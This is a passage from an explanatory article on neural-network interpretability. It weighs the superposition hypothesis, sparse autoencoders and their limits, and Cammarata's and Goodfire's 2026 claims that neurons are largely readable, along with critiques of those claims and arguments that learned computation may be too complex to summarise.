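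The hypothesis also implies that some designs should be easier to interpret than others. In a mixture-of-experts model, the neurons in unused blocks require no computation, so packing several concepts into each neuron has less benefit. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected such models to have less superposition. The Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied is of this type, so its neurons may be easier to interpret than those of a model that uses every neuron on every token.

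The toy networks show that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not that superposition accounts for most of the confusion in large models. In the main experiments, the features were independent and the networks mostly had to copy their inputs. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition itself would probably generalise to real networks, but they were much less sure that shapes like the pentagon would.

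### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation for it, though people sometimes use the terms interchangeably. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) already treated superposition as one form of polysemanticity among several.

Neurons can be polysemantic even when there are at least as many neurons as features. Suppose feature A raises two neurons equally, while feature B raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons respond to both features, but adding their activations gives A alone and subtracting them gives B alone. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of features, not by how neurons respond. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a specified kind can still recover each of them to a specified accuracy.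 The directions of A and B don't overlap, so these features aren't in superposition, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would make each neuron respond to only one of them. No rotation can do that when there are more features than neurons.

Neurons can also become polysemantic by chance. Weights start out random, so two features may happen to begin on the same neuron and stay there. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues proved that this can happen even when neurons outnumber features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activity, can also make neurons polysemantic.

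The loss function can favour mixed neurons too. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Four situations, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A's token correctly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives the lower loss, even though it involves no overlapping directions.

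This example came from a failed attempt to train models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues were willing to accept worse performance in exchange for readable neurons. They trained some models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They concluded that the approach could not work for language models. Their example also shows a limit on any method that separates mixed features after training. When the neuron fires, its activation is the same in A and in B, so nobody could tell them apart from the activation alone.

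Some apparent mixtures may come from the way researchers sort inputs into concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that a neuron active for both moneylenders and riversides may be responding to the word "bank". They compared cases where the same word has different meanings with cases where different words share a meaning. In models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the overlap was consistently greater when the word was the same. Standard measures would count this overlap as superposition. Researchers may also lack the concept that unites a neuron's triggers. For example, a neuron that fires for bats and whales would look polysemantic to someone who didn't have the concept of a mammal.

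### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features do overlap, researchers have to work out what they are from the activations alone. In general, 512 neuron activations can't determine the values of 4,096 features, but they can if only a few features are active at a time. A field of mathematics called compressed sensing is based on this fact. Shi and colleagues review how wide a layer has to be for this to work. If a single linear formula has to recover every combination of active features, the width must grow nearly with the square of the number active. With a method that searches for the sparsest solution, the width need only grow in proportion to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 30 active features, the two widths would be roughly 900 and 30, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

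Bricken and colleagues worried that the most powerful search methods might recover information from the activations that the network's next layer cannot use, since that layer computes only weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. This was one reason they chose the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that resembles an MLP block and should have similar abilities.

To train an SAE, they ran a one-layer transformer on text and saved 8 billion vectors of activations from its 512 neurons. The SAE rewrites each vector x in two steps. First, an encoder converts it to a longer list of feature activations:

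f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

Then a decoder tries to rebuild the vector from this list:

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

W_e is a table of weights, and b_d and b_e are constants. Each d is a direction in the space of neuron activations, and together the directions form the dictionary. All of these start out random, and gradient descent adjusts them to lower a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

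The training loss combines the reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between the two. Suppose an activation vector is (3, 3). A dictionary with a direction along each axis needs two features of strength 3 to rebuild it, for a penalty of 6λ. A dictionary that includes the diagonal needs only one feature of strength about 4.2, for a penalty of about 4.2λ. Training will therefore favour a diagonal direction if the neurons often fire together like this. During training, the researchers also reset any features that had stopped activating.

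The SAE gives each feature a direction but no label. Researchers propose a label by reading the texts that activate the feature most and checking which output tokens it makes more likely. They can then test the label by removing the feature or fixing it at a high value. SAE training uses no information about the model's outputs, so if a feature's effects match its label, that is evidence that the model uses the feature.

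One feature that Bricken and colleagues examined closely responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second transformer, trained from different random weights, had a very similar feature. Examining neurons one at a time would not have revealed the feature, because its direction has sizeable coefficients on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracks it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Languages are natural features to combine in one neuron, because most passages are in only one language.

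The feature seems typical in this respect. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* reports that only 4% of SAE features were explained well by a single neuron. Another 4% needed two to ten neurons, and the other 92% were spread across many. Bricken and colleagues also had one team member rate features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored zero, meaning the rater couldn't guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The difference was large, but it came from one rater, 162 features and neurons, and a very small model.

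These results are good evidence that the model uses meaningful directions that don't line up with neurons, but weaker evidence for superposition itself. We would expect a direction spread over 27 neurons if features overlap, but also if features are at right angles to each other and the network has rotated them away from the neurons. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to know whether there are more real features than neurons. They can't infer this from the number of features in the dictionary, because they choose that number themselves.

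### What sparse autoencoders leave out

An SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neuron activations with the output of an SAE with 4,096 features, the loss rose 21% as much as it would if they removed the MLP block's activity altogether. With 131,072 features, the figure fell to 5.5%. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) report in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear formula applied to the original activations could predict about half of the SAE's error vector and more than 90% of its size. Random noise would not be predictable like this, so SAEs must be missing something systematic.

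A larger dictionary reduces the error but changes the features. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. They found three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. A large dictionary also contained over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing.

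Bricken and colleagues suspect that networks have clusters of similar true features and that a small dictionary gives a useful summary of each cluster. On this view, features split in a larger dictionary because it describes the same clusters in more detail. But some of the finer features may instead be products of the sparsity penalty. Giving a common combination its own direction lowers the penalty, as in the example of the vector (3, 3), whether or not the network treats that combination as a unit. Either way, researchers can't use the dictionary to count a network's features. Interpretable-looking results alone don't show which explanation is right, since SAEs with nearly random directions also do well on several standard evaluations.

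Some features may be too rare to find. By July 2024, Olah's team had trained an SAE with 13 million features on Anthropic's model Claude. The SAE had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests that Claude has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found, or more than a billion. He called the missing features "dark matter", a term Engels and colleagues use differently. An SAE can only learn a feature that appears often enough in its training data. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about eight times in the 8 billion samples that Bricken and colleagues used. Olah thought much more efficient methods might be possible, but he was very uncertain.

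Olah's estimate assumes that a model needs a separate feature for each thing it has learned about. The model might instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for coffee, a street and a neighbourhood, in which case there could be far fewer features left to find. But if he is right, the missing features matter most for safety, because behaviour that researchers haven't seen may depend on features that are rarely active.

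Cost is another limit. Even for a transformer with only 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues needed billions of samples and dictionaries up to 256 times larger than the layer. Checking the labels can cost more than finding the features. The team estimated that using a large language model to predict 100,000 features from their descriptions on a single 4,096-token text would have cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices. Models have become cheaper to run since then, but a thorough check would need many such texts.

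### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

SAEs also rely on the assumption that a feature is a single direction. This suits a property that is either absent or present to some degree, such as Arabic script, but it works less well for the days of the week, which form a cycle. A natural way to store them is as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions, neither of which means much alone.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found many such shapes, which they call manifolds, in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote sentences that differed only in a day, temperature, colour or similar quantity, and recorded the activations. Days formed a loop, and colours formed a curved surface with hue running around it and lightness as a second dimension. Earlier studies had reported similar patterns, such as the circular representations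 of periodic concepts that Kantamneni and Tegmark described in 2025.

The shapes also affect what the model does. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved the activations from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. If the model represented the days as seven unrelated features, there would be no reason to expect the points in between to be meaningful.

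They then trained five kinds of SAE on the same layer. An SAE could in principle represent a circle with a couple of features that together span its plane, but none of the five kinds did this consistently. They broke the shapes into many partly redundant pieces, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. To represent years, most SAEs learned some features that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. A researcher could not tell from any single one of these features that the model represents time as a continuous line.

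This may explain some of the problems with SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same model can find different features because there are many equally good ways to divide a curve. Strengthening a single feature to change a model's behaviour often works badly, perhaps because it pushes the activations off the curve into a region the model doesn't normally use. Bhalla and colleagues tried to put the pieces of these curves back together by looking for groups of features that tend to fire together or exclude each other. They recovered the groups for temperature and colour without being told about them, and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They still consider the method an unreliable workaround, for use until someone designs a replacement for SAEs that looks for shapes directly.

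Curved features are compatible with superposition. Bhalla and colleagues themselves model activations as a sum of several shapes, which overlap when together they need more dimensions than the space has. Olah had already revised his definition of a linear representation in 2024 to allow for curved features. In his view, the important properties are that features combine by addition and that making a feature more intense lengthens its vector without changing its meaning. Days of the week arranged in a circle can have both properties, because each day is still a direction.

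More radically, networks might use codes that break these rules. For instance, a short vector could mean one thing and a longer vector in the same direction something unrelated. Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024 that recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences, can learn non-linear representations. It is unclear how much large transformers depend on anything similar. If they depend on it heavily, both the toy model and the SAE would be unreliable guides to them, and Olah concedes that interpretability would be "back to the drawing board".

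## The view that neurons are readable and the early tools were poor

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in early models. He had helped build the case for superposition himself. He had studied vision neurons with Chris Olah and later started OpenAI's project to label a language model's neurons automatically. In his view, design flaws in the early models made some neurons messy, and weak tools made many others look messy. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second network, such as an SAE, to untangle them.

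Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability and was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, so it gains if people believe that networks are readable. On 10 November it also published the technical companion to his essay, by Tigges and colleagues. No journal or conference appears to have reviewed either work, or the independent study that followed later that month. But Arora and colleagues, whose related paper is on the 2026 programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, found that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as SAE features, so explanations that use neurons need not have more parts.

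### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

Cammarata had seen the grid of images for InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage from the essay in which Cammarata describes opening the grid again and wondering for a few seconds what one thing the images might share. He concluded that the neuron detects a V shape.

Any two pictures have something in common, so the neuron's responses to other images matter more. According to Cammarata, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its activation the other way. The Hindustan Times article adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The description "V shape" gives a reason to expect the responses to flames and pool tables, which "cats or cars" does not. A stricter test would be to write down the description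 first and have someone else use it to predict the neuron's response to new images.

Cammarata believes that researchers missed such patterns because they described neurons with nouns. He reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, and to his knowledge nobody had noticed them. When a neuron puzzles him, he asks how he would describe it without using groups of nouns. He also found a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses written in base64. The mixture seemed arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found that both also corresponded to "pr".

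Cammarata also withdraws a second piece of evidence, a circuit from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). In that circuit, a car feature in one layer seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. *Zoom In* interpreted this as the network storing the car feature among neurons with spare capacity, for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination. This seriously undermines the original interpretation, because storing a feature in a mixture is useful only if a later part of the network can recover it, as the ReLU did in the toy networks.

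Cammarata adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind, though that may only be because few people looked. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues found is evidence that at least one small language model uses information that no single neuron holds. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Their success therefore doesn't settle the question.

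### How a neuron might acquire several meanings

Cammarata calls his alternative "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and then adds jobs that build on earlier ones. His example is a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy". It went on to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Gradient descent could produce this through small changes to a neuron that is already nearly right for each new job. A neuron that detects "iy" already fires on "diy". If its output helps predict the words that follow "diy", training will strengthen that response. Much the same words follow "do it yourself", so the model can reduce its loss further by making the neuron fire there too. *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper by Cammarata and others, proposed the idea in a subsection, but Cammarata hadn't yet watched neurons grow during training. He says that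 it now holds up everywhere he has looked.

Under superposition, two things share a neuron because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere, whereas under recursive generalization they share it because the network treats them as similar. If the mixture is arbitrary, someone labeling a neuron that responds to cars has no clue what else it responds to. If the neuron grew by small steps, its other meanings are probably similar to cars.

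Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. The "diy" neuron shows why one might think so. Each link in the chain is reasonable, but the two ends have nothing in common, and a long enough chain of reasonable links can connect almost anything. Someone who has watched the neuron develop sees one job with offshoots, but someone who sees only the finished neuron fire can't tell whether the text contained "iy" or a phrase about home repairs.

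Cammarata replies that interpretability depends little on where one draws the line around "one thing", and that it matters much more why things share a neuron. This is a fair answer to whether networks mix concepts arbitrarily, but a weaker one to what share of neurons have one meaning, because that share depends directly on how "one thing" is defined.

### InceptionV1 with a better design

The original InceptionV1 seemed to get harder to read with depth, and researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames the architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design improvements meant to help the later layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easily interpretable.

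He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. According to the superposition hypothesis, a smaller network should pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Cammarata found instead that neurons in the smaller versions cover broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have separate neurons for particular kinds. He then retrained the original, messy architecture and followed the least readable neurons he could find. He says they had spread to related concepts rather than picking up unrelated ones at random.

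This is the best evidence in the essay. Cammarata changed the network's design but kept its size and data fixed, and the difference was large, so limited room cannot have been the only reason the last layer was unreadable. The result still depends on what he counts as easily interpretable, and it concerns image networks. A language model has to store many more rare facts, and the toy networks developed superposition when features were rare.

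A simpler experiment also suggests that ordinary training can produce clean neurons. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) describes MLPs trained on artificial data that fall into clusters, each with its own rule for predicting the output. Many of the active neurons specialised in a single cluster. To check whether these neurons also responded to other clusters, the researchers divided each neuron's activation energy on its own cluster by its total activation energy. A neuron that responded equally to 25 clusters would score 0.04, and one that responded only to its own would score 1. A substantial fraction of the specialised neurons were monosemantic, and the finding held for several activation functions. Whether a network develops clean or mixed neurons may therefore depend on the structure of its data. The toy networks that showed superposition had mostly independent features, and real text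 is surely more clustered.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an older vision network, with principal components, the directions across many neurons along which the activations vary most. The most important components explained more of what the network does than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could reasonably say that it has the same kind of flaws. Running the same comparison on his retrained network would show whether he is right.

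### Why 90% does not compare with 1.7%

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for other models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters. In 2023, his project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Thezvi, who thinks the essay is important, warns that the earlier and later figures are not directly comparable.

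| Audit | Model | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons for which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation that captured over half the variance | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

The 2023 project had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanation captured more than half the variance in the neuron's activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. This test is demanding because an explanation has to account for weak activations as well as strong ones.

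A neuron can have one obvious job and still score poorly on explained variance. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on one token in a thousand, always in passages about the Titanic, and otherwise varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The strong firings contribute about 0.1 to the variance, and the small variations contribute 0.25. An explanation that predicted every strong firing perfectly but ignored the small variations would capture less than 30% of the variance. The neuron would count as unexplained by the 2023 standard, though the 2026 standard would class it as having one main job.

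The Qwen audit also counts each pole of a neuron separately, so a neuron whose positive pole tracks ships and whose negative pole tracks recipes would count as two readable poles. In 2023, a single explanation had to cover the whole neuron.

The second audit of GPT-2 XL is more informative because it holds the model fixed. With a sample of 500, sampling error could move the 70% by only about four points either way. So a newer and cleaner model can't explain most of the jump. Better tools and a more lenient criterion must together account for it, but we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. To find out, someone would have to apply the 2023 scoring to the new explanations, or the 2026 criterion to the old ones.

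Cammarata explains in a footnote how much his percentages depend on such choices. The weaker the activations an auditor includes, the more related things appear. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One of his tools also made the Titanic neuron appear to have unrelated jobs because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was coming next. When he looked more closely at strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small. He would rather not give a single score, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

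A single score can be misleading if a neuron's role depends on its layer. In 2023 *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reported a search for more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The early layers represented many features in superposition, using combinations of neurons, whereas the middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader features of the context. An average over all layers could hide early layers that largely fit the superposition hypothesis.

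Chris Potts of Stanford University was more dismissive. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. The same report includes Jacob Hilton's estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He also promised technical results, so whether Potts is right that he had little more than a hunch depends partly on the paper that followed.

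### What Tigges and colleagues measured

Tigges and colleagues named three results that would have counted against their view: neurons might rarely play an identifiable role in the computation, neurons might fire strongly on inputs too varied for any short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when and how strongly a neuron fires. The researchers looked for each result in one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

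Tigges and colleagues began with the ablation that raised the loss by 2.9%. In each layer, a router chooses a few of the model's MLP blocks, called experts, for each token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total, and the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated ones and set the other 92.2% to zero. The rise in loss was small. If the loss started at 2, for instance, the typical probability the model gave the right token would fall from about 13.5% to 12.8%.

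This result addresses a weakness in the audits. A neuron could look clean in an audit of strong activations even if, like many in the toy networks, it had secondary features that appeared only in weak ones. But if the model works almost as well without its weak activations, those features can't contribute much to its ordinary predictions. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence through their most extreme activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which are also the ones that descriptions fit best.

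The argument is weaker for rare features, which hardly affect the average loss. If the superposition hypothesis is right, these are also the features that a network should represent in superposition.

Next, Tigges and colleagues tried to count each neuron's functions without relying on human judgment about which texts are related. They traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation in a given context and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped these small circuits into clusters called modes. If a neuron fires for two kinds of text but takes part in much the same circuit both times, it has one mode. Most neurons had either one mode or one that was overwhelmingly more important than the rest.

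Modes are a partial answer to Nanda, since they replace the question of whether two texts mean the same thing with a question about what the network does. But a researcher still has to judge how different two circuits must be to count as separate modes.

Tigges and colleagues say some neurons are still "genuinely polysemantic", such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. They report that neurons with several important modes have only a few, which their methods can identify. They also describe how the rest of the network uses other active neurons to distinguish between a neuron's meanings. A label that lists both meanings may therefore be accurate without showing which one applies in a particular sentence.

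### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in plain language. The researchers tested these descriptions in three ways.

In the detection test, a second language model, the judge, read a neuron's description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when it had to tell passages where the neuron fired from random text. Random text makes the test fairly easy. If a neuron fires on mentions of the Titanic, the description "ships" might do as well as "the Titanic", because few random passages are about ships at all. Passages about other ships would be a harder test, because the judge would need the more exact description to succeed.

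The accuracy also sounds better than it would be in practice. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires strongly. Out of 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would probably pick out the right one, along with about 50 wrong ones.

The simulation test is harder because the simulated neuron has to fire on the right tokens and with roughly the right strength, so a description that only names the right topic can't do well. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put in activations that a judge had guessed, token by token, from the description alone. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Suppose the loss on some passages is 2.00 normally and 2.10 with the neuron switched off, and the best possible replacement would bring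 it down to 2.02. The most a replacement can reduce the loss is then 0.08, and 73% of that reduction brings it to about 2.04.

Finally, the agents wrote new text to activate particular neurons, and got them to fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens had. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify what the neurons respond to, and don't just summarise the examples the agents had seen. It isn't evidence that each neuron has only one meaning, because an agent could strongly activate a neuron that responds to both Colorado and tornadoes by writing only about Colorado, and never discover that it also responds to tornadoes.

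This evidence would be weaker if the same methods worked equally well on random mixtures of neurons. To check, a researcher can choose a random direction in activation space, which combines many neurons in arbitrary proportions, and look for modes there too. If those modes were just as tidy, the tidiness would come from the method. This is a real risk, because SAEs with nearly random directions do well on several standard evaluations. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute. But they measure their main figures for the descriptions against random text (the 95%) and the best possible repair (the 73%), so those figures alone don't show how much better a neuron does than a random direction would.

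### What a neuron adds to the output

The descriptions in the 2023 project were about what makes a neuron fire. The other half of a neuron's job is what it adds to the residual stream, which is always the same vector, multiplied by the activation. If one ignores the later layers and a rescaling step at the end, its effect on the score of any token is simple to work out:

change in score = activation × (output vector · unembedding vector for that token)

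The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If a neuron's dot product for "John" is −0.2 and its activation is −10, the neuron adds 2 to the score for "John", which makes "John" about seven times more likely relative to a token whose score stays the same. This effect is the same whether the prompt was about the fourth Gospel or John the Ripper. If a neuron fires for both, its list of triggers looks puzzling, but its effect on the output is simply to make "John" more likely.

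Cammarata's Titanic neuron is a similar case, because some of the text that triggered it seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat". If this is common, many neurons that looked polysemantic in 2023 had a single function, which the tools of the time missed because they examined what activated a neuron rather than how it affected the output.

Output vectors can also make neurons look simpler than they are. Every pole pushes in one fixed direction by construction, so a single output direction is not evidence that the neuron is simple. The tokens it promotes must also have something in common and be the reason the network uses the neuron. This is most plausible near the end of a model. A neuron in an early layer acts mainly through later neurons that take its output as input, so the tokens it promotes directly may be irrelevant. Even in the "John" example, someone who sees the neuron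 fire learns that "John" has become more likely but not which John the text is about.

### Where superposition could remain

Superposition would remain even if every neuron were clean. The hypothesis is that models represent more features than an activation space has dimensions, and the neurons in an MLP block are only one such space. The residual stream is another, and it has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. If most neurons stand for different things, the vectors they add to the residual stream must overlap, and the cleaner and more specialised the neurons are, the more crowded it must be. A researcher with a good label for every neuron would therefore still have to separate the connections that matter from interference.

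Dictionary methods may have been finding neurons all along. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, using a few active features at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of these features are "neurons in disguise". This supports Cammarata's view, since the transcoders could have learned any direction but often learned that of an existing neuron.

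The same paper has some evidence on the other side, from "student" networks that learn to imitate a "teacher". In a narrow student, 9% of the teacher's neurons had a close match among the student's weights. Another 7% had no match, but the student still reproduced most of their effect, apparently by combining several of its own neurons. To measure a teacher neuron's effect, the researchers compared tokens on which it was among the 32 most active neurons with all other tokens. They then checked whether the student kept at least 70% of the difference along the neuron's output direction.

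Cammarata's small vision networks dealt with limited capacity by learning broader concepts, whereas this student seems to have encoded some of the original neurons as combinations of its own. The evidence for this is weak, because the student's neurons predicted the activations of the hidden 7% with an R² of 0.62, not much better than the 0.53 for neurons that had neither a match nor a preserved effect. The comparison is also limited because the student had to copy another network's neurons rather than learn its own.

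### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. On 28 November, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) reported the same kind of measurement for 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group allowed the loss to rise by 2.9% and looked for the smallest share of neurons it could keep within this limit, rather than fixing the share in advance as Tigges and colleagues had.

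In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
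| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Some of the rise may come from the way the test works. Larger models have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount, which makes the test stricter for them. The test also keeps the most strongly activated neurons, which aren't always the most useful, because a weakly active neuron with a long output vector can have more effect than a strongly active one with a short vector. Neither point is likely to explain a twentyfold increase.

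Inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% excludes the neurons in the Qwen model's shared expert, which runs on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With those neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same limit. The model is still sparser than any of the Gemma models by this measure, but by a smaller margin than the 7.8% figure suggests.

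The router may also make neurons look cleaner. It sends similar tokens to the same expert, so the neurons in that expert receive only a narrow range of inputs and have little chance to respond to anything else. Inneratom-ai took two mixture-of-experts models and grouped the same tokens with k-means clustering instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent cleanness came from grouping the tokens. Inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the result may not carry over.

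Despite its title, the post doesn't test whether neurons have one meaning. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and every one could be perfectly readable. Inneratom-ai say they will test the 90% claim in a separate study that labels neurons, and they have asked Goodfire to point out mistakes. The post's results do give a reason to doubt that larger models will be easier to understand because their neurons are narrower. Cammarata may be right that a narrow neuron is easier to label, but fully explaining one token in the largest Gemma model would take hundreds of thousands of those labels and an account of how the neurons act on one another.

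## The view that the learned computation is too complex to summarise

Someone with an accurate label for every neuron in a large model might still not understand it, because nobody could read all the labels, let alone remember them. Some researchers think the real obstacle is that what a network has learned is too complicated for a short summary. If they are right, better tools and better units will help only up to a point.

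The argument has two premises. First, an explanation that people can use must be much shorter than the network. Second, much of the information a network learns about the world can't be compressed without loss. So a large network may have no explanation that is both short and complete.

The first premise is that people can understand only so much. A model with 32 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes. An explanation a thousandth of that size would still be about ten million words long, or a hundred long books.

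Whether the second premise is true depends on what the network has learned. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 has 12,769 entries, but the rule for addition can replace it. If the same table were filled with random numbers from 0 to 112, there would almost certainly be no rule to replace it, and an exact description would take about 87,000 bits. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, models trained on randomised data may memorise it but never learn to generalise. Knowledge of the real world can be summarised more briefly than the random table, but not as briefly as the table of sums.

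### Go, balloons and a hundred lines of code

Two years after Kording's study of the microprocessor with Jonas, he and Timothy Lillicrap pointed out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can understand the code, but the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how it worked.

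Lillicrap and Kording compare two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a compact set of rules that does the same for Go, and people who tried to distil the game into instructional books have largely failed. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules of good Go play as heavy-tailed, meaning that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones still contain a lot of information about how to play better. If a language model's mechanisms are also heavy-tailed, a summary of the ten most important would leave out much that matters.

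Their example of knowledge about the world is what people know about balloons. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song is about red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object, and probably more than a megabyte of information about their own language.

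Lillicrap and Kording also cite attempts to shrink networks. As of 2019, researchers could not readily compress a network trained on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, or weights, and even the compressed versions were not readable. This is only indirect evidence that the learned computation is too complex to summarise, because a failed attempt at compression doesn't rule out a shorter description, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object. A network may also need many weights to compute something that people can describe in a few lines.

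The balloon example is more convincing about a model's store of facts than about the mechanisms that use them. The description of induction heads, for example, covers any name that recurs in a document without listing the names. A complete explanation of a model might therefore combine a short account of its mechanisms with a very long list of facts for people to consult. But this works only if the model keeps the two reasonably separate, which nobody designed it to do.

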